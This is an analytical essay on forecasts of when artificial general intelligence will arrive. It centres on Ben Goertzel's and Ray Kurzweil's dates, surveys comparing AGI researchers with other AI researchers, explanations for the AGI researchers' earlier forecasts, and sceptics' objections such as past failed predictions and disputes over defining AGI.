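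In early 2024, Goertzel told Koetsier in *AGI in 3 to 8 years* that he expected AGI in three to eight years, which is 2027 to 2032. By AGI he meant a machine with the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day". He gave the same range that year at a summit in Panama and thought 2029 or 2030 most likely, as Al-Sibai reported in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*. That headline overstates his forecast, because the three to eight years were for human-level AGI, and he expected a radically superhuman one within a few years after that.

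Goertzel's definition of AGI is demanding. He told Koetsier that systems short of AGI might make 80 to 95 per cent of human jobs obsolete, since most work repeats what someone has done before. He used to think only AGI could have such a broad economic effect. AGI could therefore arrive by OpenAI's economic definition well before Goertzel would say it had.

In 2026, Goertzel gave slightly different dates for AGI to different audiences. In January, he wrote that his best guess was 2027–28 and that a breakthrough in 2026 was "possible, not probable". Mint reported in April that he had told Forbes AGI was two to three years away, which means 2028 or 2029. That spring, he gave Shapira a date of 2029 but said AGI might come in 2027 or slip to around 2032.

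His dates vary similarly in other interviews. In TechRadar's *Well, the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad*, he says AGI is three to five years away, which he calls about the same as 2029. Wilser, the host of the podcast *AI-Curious*, introduced an episode with Goertzel's prediction that AGI could arrive in one to three years. Nearly all these dates fall within the range he has given since 2024, and a difference of a year means little, so he probably hasn't changed his mind.

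In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there", and Nvidia's Huang made a similar claim. The AGI Society replied that neither had given a definition or a test.

### Where 2029 comes from

Goertzel now bases his date on the work of Ray Kurzweil, who forecast human-level AI by 2029 in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil worked from hardware trends, not from a design for a mind. As Goertzel explained to Shapira, Kurzweil and a colleague fitted curves to data on the growth of computing power and projected that by 2029 a desktop computer or a single server would have roughly the capability of a human brain. Kurzweil expected the software to catch up.

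This method tolerates large errors because the growth is exponential. Suppose a computer has a thousandth of the power it needs, and its power doubles every year. It will have enough in ten years, since ten doublings multiply the power by 1,024. If the brain turns out to be a thousand times more powerful than the forecaster thought, the date is only ten years later.

But the growth has to continue for decades, and each kind of hardware eventually reaches a limit. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil argues that another kind always takes over. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until any smaller ones could not hold a vacuum, and then transistors replaced them. He expects computers built in three dimensions to follow once transistors are only a few atoms wide.

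Kurzweil told a meeting of AI researchers in July 2006 that a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years, as Chao and Aggarwal recorded in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (2006). To pass, a machine has to imitate a person in a written conversation. Goertzel had written in 2001 that the test was useless as a guide for building AI. He has adopted Kurzweil's year, but his standard of a smart human on their best day is not quite the same as passing the test.

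The extrapolation is weakest on software. According to IFLScience's *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029*, Goertzel said in 2024 that an individual computer would probably have about the computing power of a brain "by 2029, 2030". He expects AGI at around the same time because better hardware lets researchers experiment with more kinds of AI software. This is a good reason to expect progress, but not to expect the software to be finished in the year when one computer matches one brain. It might take another decade, or it might come first, since a laboratory with ten thousand servers does not have to wait until one server is enough.

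Goertzel used to distance himself more from Kurzweil. He introduced the dates in his 2007 talk as a "potshot" at some of Kurzweil's predictions. In his journal article *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), he concluded that Kurzweil had described in detail one plausible scenario, in which human-level AI arrives first through brain emulation. He later told Shapira that he had agreed with Kurzweil about 2029 at the time. But in the 2007 talk he gave 2020 for his own route and about 2040 for emulation, so either he has misremembered or he regarded 2029 as a compromise between the two.

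### Why he does not expect to wait until 2045

Kurzweil did not expect the Singularity until 2045, when, as Goertzel puts it, a laptop would be more intelligent than the whole human species. If we crudely count the species as eight billion brains, a computer equal to one brain in 2029 would need 33 doublings to match them all, or one about every six months over sixteen years. That is already very fast, but Goertzel thinks Kurzweil underestimated the speed of progress after 2029.

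His reason is the intelligence explosion that Good described. Goertzel considers today's software badly optimised, down to the operating system, and roughly estimates that an AGI could start by rewriting its own software to run 10 to 100 times more efficiently on the same machines. If hardware doubled in power every two years, it would take about 13 years to provide the same hundredfold gain. The AGI could then have chip factories adjust their methods to suit it, which might bring another gain of about a hundredfold in a further year or two.

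Goertzel told Shapira that AGI would become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months, and far more so within another year or two. He would have said a week, except that the AGI might be careful about altering itself. He said he would be careful too if he could upgrade his own brain with a soldering iron.

Together these gains come to a factor of 10,000 at most, far short of eight billion. Goertzel told Koetsier that he defines a superintelligence as an AGI significantly more intelligent than all of humanity at its best. By the crude count, reaching that level would take further rounds of improvement, and he does suggest that the AGI might invent a new type of hardware. The general argument is reasonable, since language models are already good at mathematics and programming, and a human-level AGI would presumably be better. But the hundredfold gain and the six-month estimate are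 both guesses.

### How far has the date moved?

Between early 2007 and spring 2026, Goertzel's predicted date for AGI moved from 2020 to 2029, or about half a year per year. That rate is about halfway between sticking to a fixed date and saying "ten years from now" every year. Over those nineteen years, his horizon shrank from thirteen years to three. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, the last three years would take 3 ÷ (10/19), or 5.7 years, and AGI would arrive around the beginning of 2032.

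How far Goertzel's date has slipped depends heavily on the starting point. Since his April 2001 forecast of about 2005, it has slipped 24 years in 25, so the predicted wait has shortened by only about a year. Since his 2006 talk, it has slipped 13 years in 20. The date moved eleven years between 2001 and 2006, to 2016, and stayed there until 2009. By 2018 it had slipped by up to twelve more years, to 2028 at the latest. It has since slipped a little further, to 2029, but has barely moved since 2024.

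The conditions matter even more than the starting point. Goertzel's 2020 date assumed a concerted effort to build AGI, and he said in the same talk that this was not happening. He did not say how long his own route would take without it. The 2029 date has no such condition. When Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known how hard people would try, Goertzel answered that the curves already include this, because people put serious money into a technology only after it has proved itself, and past data on computing reflects that habit.

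So the nine years are the difference between what Goertzel thought *could* happen in 2007 and what he thinks *will* happen now. The only date in the 2007 talk that did not depend on special funding was 2040, for brain emulation, and his current forecast is eleven years earlier than that. This second comparison is too generous, because he hoped another route would succeed long before 2040, but it is no less valid than the nine-year one.

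"Ten years if we really, really try" could also mean ten years from whenever people start trying. Goertzel did not use it that way when he counted down to 2016, but he now defends it in roughly this way. He told Shapira that humanity is finally trying, and that it took ChatGPT to persuade funders. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so on this reading the forecast he made in 2006 runs until late 2032 and has not yet failed.

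## What did AGI researchers as a group forecast, and why earlier than others?

Goertzel's colleagues were more cautious about dates than he was. In 2009, the year he told a Singularity Summit that a positive Singularity could be seven years away, he helped survey people at the AGI conference. Their median date for a machine that could pass the Turing test was 2040. Only a minority of AGI researchers had short timelines, meaning that they expected AGI within about ten years. AGI researchers tended to give earlier dates than other people in AI, but the gap between the median dates ranges from about eight years to about thirty, depending on whom the pollsters asked and how they worded the question.

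### The conference surveys

Only 21 people answered the 2009 survey reported in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010). Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, eight worked at research organisations or companies, and the other two were a non-profit administrator and a patent lawyer. The respondents gave dates for four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third grader, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human level.

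AI Impacts is a research project, led by Katja Grace, that collects forecasts about AI. According to its *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent in 2009 put the chance of a machine passing the Turing test at 10 per cent by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. When some respondents asked which version of the test to consider, the organisers suggested an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes by trickery.

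The respondents disagreed about the order of the milestones. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, since a machine taking the test would have to hide its superior abilities. Another expected better language processing to let a machine pass a third-grade exam before any machine was as intelligent as a third-grader. Most doubted that massive funding would change the dates much.

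Two years later James Barrat and Goertzel emailed a much cruder survey to people who had registered for the 2011 conference. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that 60 of more than 200 replied. Each chose a period in which AGI, "however I define it", would be effectively implemented. Nearly half chose "before 2030" and nearly 90 per cent expected it before 2100. The median answer fell in the next period, 2030 to 2049, presumably near its start. That looks about a decade earlier than the 2009 result, but the difference may reflect the open definition of AGI rather than a change in expectations. Someone who counted a competent digital assistant as AGI could answer "before 2030" without contradicting a colleague who chose a later date because they required AGI to do Nobel-quality work.

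*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) provides the best comparison between AGI researchers and others. Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They chose a new term so that respondents would not associate the questionnaire with any camp. They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of reaching that level. The table gives each group's medians.

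| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at the 2012 AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
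| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |

The AGI researchers' date for a 50 per cent chance was only eight to ten years earlier than the other groups' dates. For a 10 per cent chance, the Greek researchers gave an earlier date than the AGI researchers. The groups' averages are even closer, at 2073 for the AGI conferences and 2072 for the most cited authors, but they mean little because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few people chose very distant ones.

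The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen next. The AGI researchers thought superintelligence would almost certainly follow within 30 years, whereas the most cited authors gave it at most a 50 per cent chance. The AGI researchers also had more confidence in copying the brain. Some 46 per cent of them named whole brain emulation among the approaches likely to contribute most, and none of the most cited authors did.

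Müller and Bostrom's combined median was also 2040, but it may not represent AI experts in general, because the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Anyone who belonged to two groups was counted in both. The AGI researchers were also much more likely to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at the 2011 conference, wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three answers, too few to show whether the majority who had stayed silent expected later dates.

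By 2018 the forecast dates were closer. GoodAI and Goertzel's SingularityNET, two companies that were trying to build AGI, polled people at that year's Prague conference on human-level AI. Robitzski reports that 37 per cent expected people to create human-level AI within ten years, 28 per cent thought it would take twenty, and 2 per cent thought it would never exist. That puts the median between 2028 and 2038. One speaker, Kenneth Stanley of Uber AI Labs, was far less sure. When asked to name a date for fun, he answered "between 20 and 2,000 years".

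### Legg's curve

In 2009, Shane Legg published a curve giving the probability that AGI would exist by each date. AIgazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline* describes the curve as starting near zero in the early 2010s, climbing steeply after 2020 and passing 50 per cent in the late 2020s. Legg thought the most likely year was around 2025, but his expected date, the average of all the possible years weighted by their probabilities, was about 2028. The average is later because AGI did not yet exist in 2009, so it could arrive at most sixteen years before 2025 but could also arrive a century after.

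Legg wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he stood by that estimate when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him more than a decade later, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI*. Few forecasters in this field have kept the same estimate for so long. The median respondent at the AGI conferences gave a 50% chance by 2040, twelve years later than Legg's date.

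Legg's forecast for 2028 has become less clear. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gives even odds to an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would cover exceptional achievements such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years after that. His date for AGI has therefore slipped to between 2031 and 2034 if he originally meant full AGI, but has not changed if he meant minimal AGI all along.

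### What other AI researchers expected

In 2006, the same year Goertzel gave his talk about ten years to a positive Singularity, Dartmouth College in New Hampshire held AI@50, a conference marking 50 years since the workshop that founded the field. The audience, which included prominent researchers and graduate students, voted on the earliest date by which machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results from the organisers. Of 123 voters, 50 (41 per cent) chose "more than 50 years", another 50 chose "never", and only six said within ten years.

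This group did differ from the AGI researchers, but the question's wording exaggerates the difference. A machine could pass a Turing test or do most jobs without reproducing every aspect of human intelligence, and some of those who voted "never" may have been thinking of feelings or consciousness.

A 2016 survey of AAAI fellows has a similar problem. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 193 of them when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online chronology, reports that none of them expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent said 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent said more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. The 67.5 per cent would include anyone who expected human-level AI in 2035 and superintelligence a decade later. The fellows were clearly more sceptical than the people at AGI conferences, but the results don't show by how many years.

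AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, polling researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the newest survey. The project borrowed the phrase "high-level machine intelligence" but defines it much more strictly, as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

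Respondents gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in the second, 2047 in the third and 2042 in the fourth, according to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023. Over the whole series, the forecast date went from 45 years away to 18.

AI Impacts published the newest survey in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024. Only about 10 per cent of the invited researchers responded, and those at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because their employers now publish less. A low response rate does not always distort the results. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for such distortion in the 2023 survey and found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

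The choice of question matters far more. In the same 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50 per cent date for that was 2098, 56 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts does not know exactly why the dates differ so much, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same discrepancy in the first survey, with a median of 100 years for full automation, more than twice the wait for high-level machine intelligence.

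Where the same poll or collection covered both AGI researchers and other AI researchers, their median dates were at most 31 years apart. Changing the question can therefore move the date by more than the gap between the groups, so we cannot learn much about which group was more optimistic from surveys that use different questions. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* says that its headline date is biased because it leaves out the answers about occupations. AI Impacts' later *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pooled both questions and got a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. Quoting only a date in the 2040s means relying on the more optimistic question.

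Two surveys from 2026 update the comparison, but their results differ. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and experienced forecasters. Their median forecast was 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

In October the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when a system would be able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent thought such a system already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five years. Nearly half of them thus expected AGI by late 2028, compared with the 37 per cent who had named roughly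 that date in Prague. The online poll was small, but such a result from ordinary AI researchers would have been hard to imagine in 2006.

### Forecasts made in public

Goertzel gave his own dates in talks and interviews, which is how most famous forecasts are made public. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, commissioned a collection of such public predictions. AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 entries to 65, mainly by removing survey results, duplicates and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. Where possible, it then interpreted each remaining prediction as the first year in which human-level AI would be more likely than not to exist.

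AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median of 2033 for predictions that AGI researchers made from 2000 onwards and 2051 for those of other AI researchers. About 85 per cent of the AGI researchers named an earlier date than the median AI researcher. The median was about 2030 for futurists and 2101 for a miscellaneous group of outsiders. These dates are rough, because a forecaster who says that AI will obviously exist by the year 3000 is counted as predicting 3000, even if he privately expects it in 2040.

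The 18-year gap comes from public statements by 13 AGI researchers and 16 others, so a few people could change it by years. It is nearly twice the largest gap in Müller and Bostrom's poll. People who volunteer a prediction tend to have something exciting to say, and AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later. But this selection effect can't be the whole explanation for the gap, because the gap was even wider in Kruel's interviews, which AI Impacts counts as something between a survey and a statement. The median dates there were 2031 for AGI researchers and 2062 for other AI researchers.

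In the MIRI collection, there was almost no correlation (-0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI. This contradicts a popular theory, known as the Maes-Garreau law, that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it. If that were true, older forecasters should predict shorter waits than younger ones.

In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala wrongly concluded from the same collection that AI experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. The result was widely noticed. If it had been right, years of work on AI would have made no difference to a person's forecast, and there would have been little reason to listen to AGI researchers or their critics.

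Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding to an apparently misread spreadsheet column. The public data had no column for whether a person was an expert, but it had columns for how each prediction was reached, including "expert authority", which meant roughly that the forecast rested on an expert's unexplained intuition. This category applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong must have misread the column.

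The mix-up put Goertzel and Marcus Hutter among the non-experts, presumably because they had given reasons for their dates. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion but not on another. Armstrong and Sotala's comparison was closer to one between predictions with and without an explanation.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by group and found that 54 per cent of those by AGI researchers were for a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for outsiders. The correction therefore removes the evidence that experts and non-experts forecast alike. It doesn't show that the experts forecast better, since their predictions could differ because they are less accurate.

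### Did they know more?

Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considers three explanations for the gap: expertise, the planning fallacy and selection. The expertise explanation is that AGI researchers were close enough to the work to see what was coming, and others did not yet know about it.

If that were true, other researchers should have moved towards the AGI researchers' dates as the news spread, and they did. By late 2024, the AI Impacts respondents forecast 2042, almost the same date as respondents at the AGI conferences had given in 2009 and 2012, and for a harder target. But their largest shift, of twelve years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released. They were probably reacting to ChatGPT, which anyone could try, and would have done so even if the AGI conferences had never taken place.

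If AGI researchers shared inside knowledge, they should also agree to some extent, but there is little sign that they do. The people at AGI-09 disagreed about whether a machine would win a Nobel Prize before it could pass for human in conversation. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the AGI researchers' dates for even odds had a standard deviation of 144 years, against 110 for the most cited authors, though a few extreme answers inflate both figures.

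More recently, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the accuracy of people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with that of people who expected it later. The two groups predicted the year's progress about equally well. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. These forecasters were not the AGI researchers of 2009, and forecasting one year is different from forecasting twenty.

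### Did they underestimate their own projects?

The planning fallacy is the common tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when similar projects have overrun. Goertzel is a likely example, since his schedule for Webmind grew no more cautious after the company closed. An AGI researcher's optimistic schedule for their own work implies an early date for AGI, while a machine vision specialist can be just as optimistic about her own project without predicting when AGI will arrive.

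The early history of AI fits this explanation. When the whole field was trying to build general intelligence, its members gave early dates too. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. All six pre-1980 predictions in the MIRI collection gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64.

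Other evidence fits the overconfidence explanation less well. If people are overconfident because they have a favourite design, they should give earlier dates than people who don't believe in that design. Müller and Bostrom looked for such links between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave, and found none worth reporting.

The dates also don't quite fit a uniform planning fallacy, in which AGI researchers would shorten every wait by the same fraction. Counting from 2013, the most cited authors forecast waits of 11, 37 and 57 years for the three probabilities. The AGI researchers forecast 9, 27 and 52 years, which are shorter by 18, 27 and 9 per cent. This is only weak evidence against a uniform planning fallacy, because just 29 of the most cited authors replied and so many people chose round numbers.

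### Did optimists choose the field?

Selection can make AGI researchers' forecasts earlier than other people's even if nobody has made a mistake. Young researchers who think AGI is twenty years away are probably more likely to work on it than those who think it is a century away. Grace finds it hard to imagine that this has no effect.

Selection can make AGI researchers' forecasts much earlier than those of AI researchers overall, even if nobody reasons badly or changes their mind on joining the field. Suppose the dates when AI researchers expect AGI follow a normal distribution around 2050 with a standard deviation of 20 years, so that about two-thirds fall between 2030 and 2070. Suppose also that the most optimistic third, those with dates before about 2041, go into AGI. Half of them, or a sixth of all researchers, have dates earlier than the new field's median. In a normal distribution,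 a sixth of the values lie more than 0.97 standard deviations below the mean. The AGI researchers' median is therefore 2031, about 19 years (0.97 × 20) earlier than the median for all AI researchers.

A pollster would find an even larger gap between the two fields, because the remaining two-thirds no longer include the optimists. Their median forecast rises to about 2059, 28 years later than the other field's.

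This is close to the 31-year gap in Kruel's interviews, but the standard deviation of 20 years was only an assumption. With 13 years, the same calculation gives the MIRI collection's gap of 18 years, and with 7 it gives Müller and Bostrom's gap of 10. Since the model can match any gap if this one number is changed, matching one doesn't confirm it. The planning fallacy can explain the 18-year gap equally well. If the public predictions date from around 2008, AGI researchers who cut every predicted wait by about two-fifths would also turn a median of 2051 into one of 2033. Grace compared the shapes of the curves she would expect from each explanation and found that all of them roughly fitted the data.

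The assumed share of researchers who join, a third, is also much too high. Goertzel estimated in 2007 that 2.5 per cent of the researchers at a large AI conference wanted to talk about human-level intelligence. If these were strictly the most optimistic 2.5 per cent, their median forecast in the example would be about 45 years earlier than the whole field's. No survey found a gap anywhere near that large. People evidently choose a speciality for many reasons besides their expectations about AGI, such as a supervisor, a job offer or a liking for logic.

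Even proof of a selection effect would not show which group was right. In the example, the AGI researchers forecast AGI 19 years earlier than their colleagues, but if it arrives in 2031, the colleagues will have been wrong. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* makes the narrower point that forecasters who are unbiased but uncertain will look biased as a group if only the optimists enter the field. That is a reason not to treat a poll at an AGI conference as the opinion of experts in general.

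Separating selection from the planning fallacy would require asking students for their AGI dates before they chose a speciality and again after several years of work. Selection would explain the gap if the future AGI researchers already gave early dates as students, while the planning fallacy would be the better explanation if their dates moved closer only after they had a project of their own to finish. In the AGI conference surveys, people gave their dates only once, after they had joined the field.

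## Why did sceptics reject the short timelines?

Sceptics rejected dates such as 2016 for AGI for different reasons. Some thought AGI would take many more decades. Some thought the methods of the day would never produce it, although other methods might. A few thought no machine could ever have general intelligence. At the AI@50 conference in 2006, "more than 50 years" and "never" got the same number of votes, though evidence for one of those answers may have no bearing on the other.

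AGI researchers had heard the objections many times. Wang lists eight that he and Goertzel answered in the proceedings of the 2006 workshop. The table's right-hand column shows what each objection would mean for a forecast if it were true.

| Objection | Consequence for a forecast |
|---|---|
| AGI is impossible | Every date is wrong |
| There is no such thing as general intelligence | The date has no clear meaning |
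| General-purpose systems are not as good as special-purpose ones | None, but fewer people will want to build AGI |
| Current AI already includes AGI | None, but AGI needs no separate field |
| It is too early to work on AGI | The date should be later |
| AGI is nothing but hype | The forecaster's word is poor evidence |
| AGI research is not fruitful | AGI will have to come from somewhere else |
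| AGI is dangerous | None, but there is a reason to delay |

Wang and Goertzel were defending AGI as a field of research, and of the complaints against it, only the one that it is too early is directly about time. Wang attributes some of the doubts to misunderstandings of what AGI researchers want or what computers can do. But he does not defend specific dates, and he considers a statement that AGI will arrive in a certain year only a personal opinion. That left Goertzel to defend the short timelines against critics who had seen similar predictions before.

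### Earlier forecasts had failed

By 2006, people had been promising thinking machines for half a century. Mitchell (2021) collects examples in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks, to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, predicted in 1961 that something not far from the robots of science fiction would emerge within 10 or 15 years. Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast also failed. Mitchell dates it to 1960 in this paper, but attributes it to a 1965 book in a later article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. According to the later article, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with general intelligence "in from three to eight years", the same range Goertzel gave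 in 2024.

Goertzel did not deny this history, but he blamed the earlier failures mainly on wrong concepts and thought he had better ones. Simon and Minsky had presumably thought the same about theirs. Mitchell describes a cycle in which a new technique brings confident forecasts and generous funding, then progress stalls and the funding dries up. The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned of such a collapse in 1984, and it came about five years later.

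Laplace's rule of succession is a rough way to decide how much this record should count. Under the rule, the chance of success after n failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). If each decade is one attempt, the field had failed five times between its founding in 1956 and Goertzel's 2006 talk. The chance that AGI would arrive in the sixth decade is then 1 in 7, or about 14 per cent, and the chance that it would arrive in the sixth or seventh is 25 per cent.

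The rule assumes that the chance is unknown but the same in every decade. That probably underestimates the chance in later decades, which had much faster computers. Even so, anyone who was confident of AGI by 2016 needed strong evidence that this attempt was different, and Goertzel had only an unfinished design. The failed forecasts give no support to the claim that AGI will never arrive, because every forecast that a technology would have arrived by now fails until the technology does arrive.

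### Is there a definite thing to forecast?

A date for AGI means little if AGI is not clearly defined. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, write that the term "famously lacks a precise meaning", and that its definitions mostly serve the financial interests or ideology of the people who use them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that he has no one-sentence definition. According to a leaked document, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to define AGI as a system that can generate $100 billion in profit.

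Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep neural networks, objects to the word "general". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), he and three co-authors argue that people seem general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Some animals navigate by echo, which people do poorly. The researchers also argue that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest chess player in history, is bad at chess by any standard except the human one, because writing a program that beats him is not particularly difficult. They conclude that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world. They want the field to aim for systems that adapt quickly to important tasks, whether or not people can do them.

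Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a human brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

AGI researchers had already conceded this. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel says it is broadly accepted that neither people nor any real machine can have unlimited generality. Wang says that no AGI researcher has ever proposed a system that can solve all problems. The disagreement with LeCun is therefore mostly about whether "general" is a good word for human intelligence.

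Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every problem. Suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to predict the third. There are eight possible three-digit strings, and any fixed rule is right for exactly four of them. If all eight are equally likely, no rule beats guessing. But if only 000 and 111 occur, the rule "repeat the second digit" is always right. The theorem rules out a system that does well in every conceivable world, but not one that does well on the problems people face, because these all come from one world with a good deal of regularity.

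Goertzel is not troubled that AGI lacks a crisp definition. He points out that biologists have no crisp definition of life either, yet they still study viruses and make synthetic organisms. This is a good defence of research, but it works poorly for a forecast, which has to specify what would fulfil it. A biologist who predicts that somebody will create life in a laboratory by 2030, for example, has to say whether a virus would count.

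Some sceptics think AGI can be defined. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of deep learning, put his name to a 2025 definition that compares an AI's scores on a battery of tests with the abilities of a well-educated adult. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, Marcus admits that developers can game benchmarks and that the weight given to each test is fairly arbitrary, but he expects better tests to replace these. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the same definition because they do not think human cognition is general.

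If a forecaster states a test, it no longer matters much whether "AGI" is the right name for a system that passes it. Goertzel's standard, a really smart human on their best day, is only part of a test because he hasn't said which tasks the human would have to do.

### The complexity brake

Kurzweil's dates drew a different kind of objection from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves, who argued in 2011 that the Singularity would not come by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Getting the software would mean understanding the brain in scientific detail, finding a way to duplicate it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science.

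Allen and Greaves thought the opposite was happening. They wrote that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more," because closer study keeps revealing more variation (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). They called this the complexity brake. For example, if neuroscientists begin a year with 100 open questions, answer 10 and discover 15 new ones, they know more than they did but have 105 open questions. If the number keeps growing by 5% a year, they will have about 265 after twenty years.

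In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, since Allen cited only an essay from 2001. On the brain itself, Kurzweil answered that its design has to fit into the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters worth two bits each, or 750 million bytes before removing repetition. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections. The genome cannot specify them one by one, so they must come from repeated patterns and from learning.

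Kurzweil is right that the brain's genetic plan must be much shorter than a description of the finished brain, but a short plan can be very hard to understand. A page of computer code can produce output that nobody could trace back to it, and biologists have had the human genome for more than twenty years without being able to derive a theory of thought from it.

Goertzel could give a simpler answer, because his route did not depend on understanding the brain. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, he described a future in which human-level AI comes first from programs that are not humanlike and act in virtual worlds. The complexity brake would not slow that work directly. Large language models have since advanced a great deal without a detailed theory of the brain, which suggests that Allen and Greaves were wrong if they thought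 that creating an equivalent of the brain from scratch required one.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2008) wrote that if someone forced him at gunpoint to guess, he would call human-level AI "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", with possible surprises along the way. Researchers in his field can often state a problem perfectly and know exactly what would count as a solution, yet have no idea how to find one. He had learned to look for easier questions that somebody would have to answer first, and he saw plenty of them in AI. He also rejected the idea that a field must be either failing or on track to reach its ultimate goal within our lifetimes.

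Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He said that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible even when they were five years off. This is a fair reply to a forecast of "centuries or millennia". But if nobody can tell whether AGI is five years away or fifty, a forecast of five years is no better founded than one of fifty. Goertzel could answer this objection only by claiming that he knew how to build AGI. He did claim this, so the credibility of his dates depended on whether his design would work.

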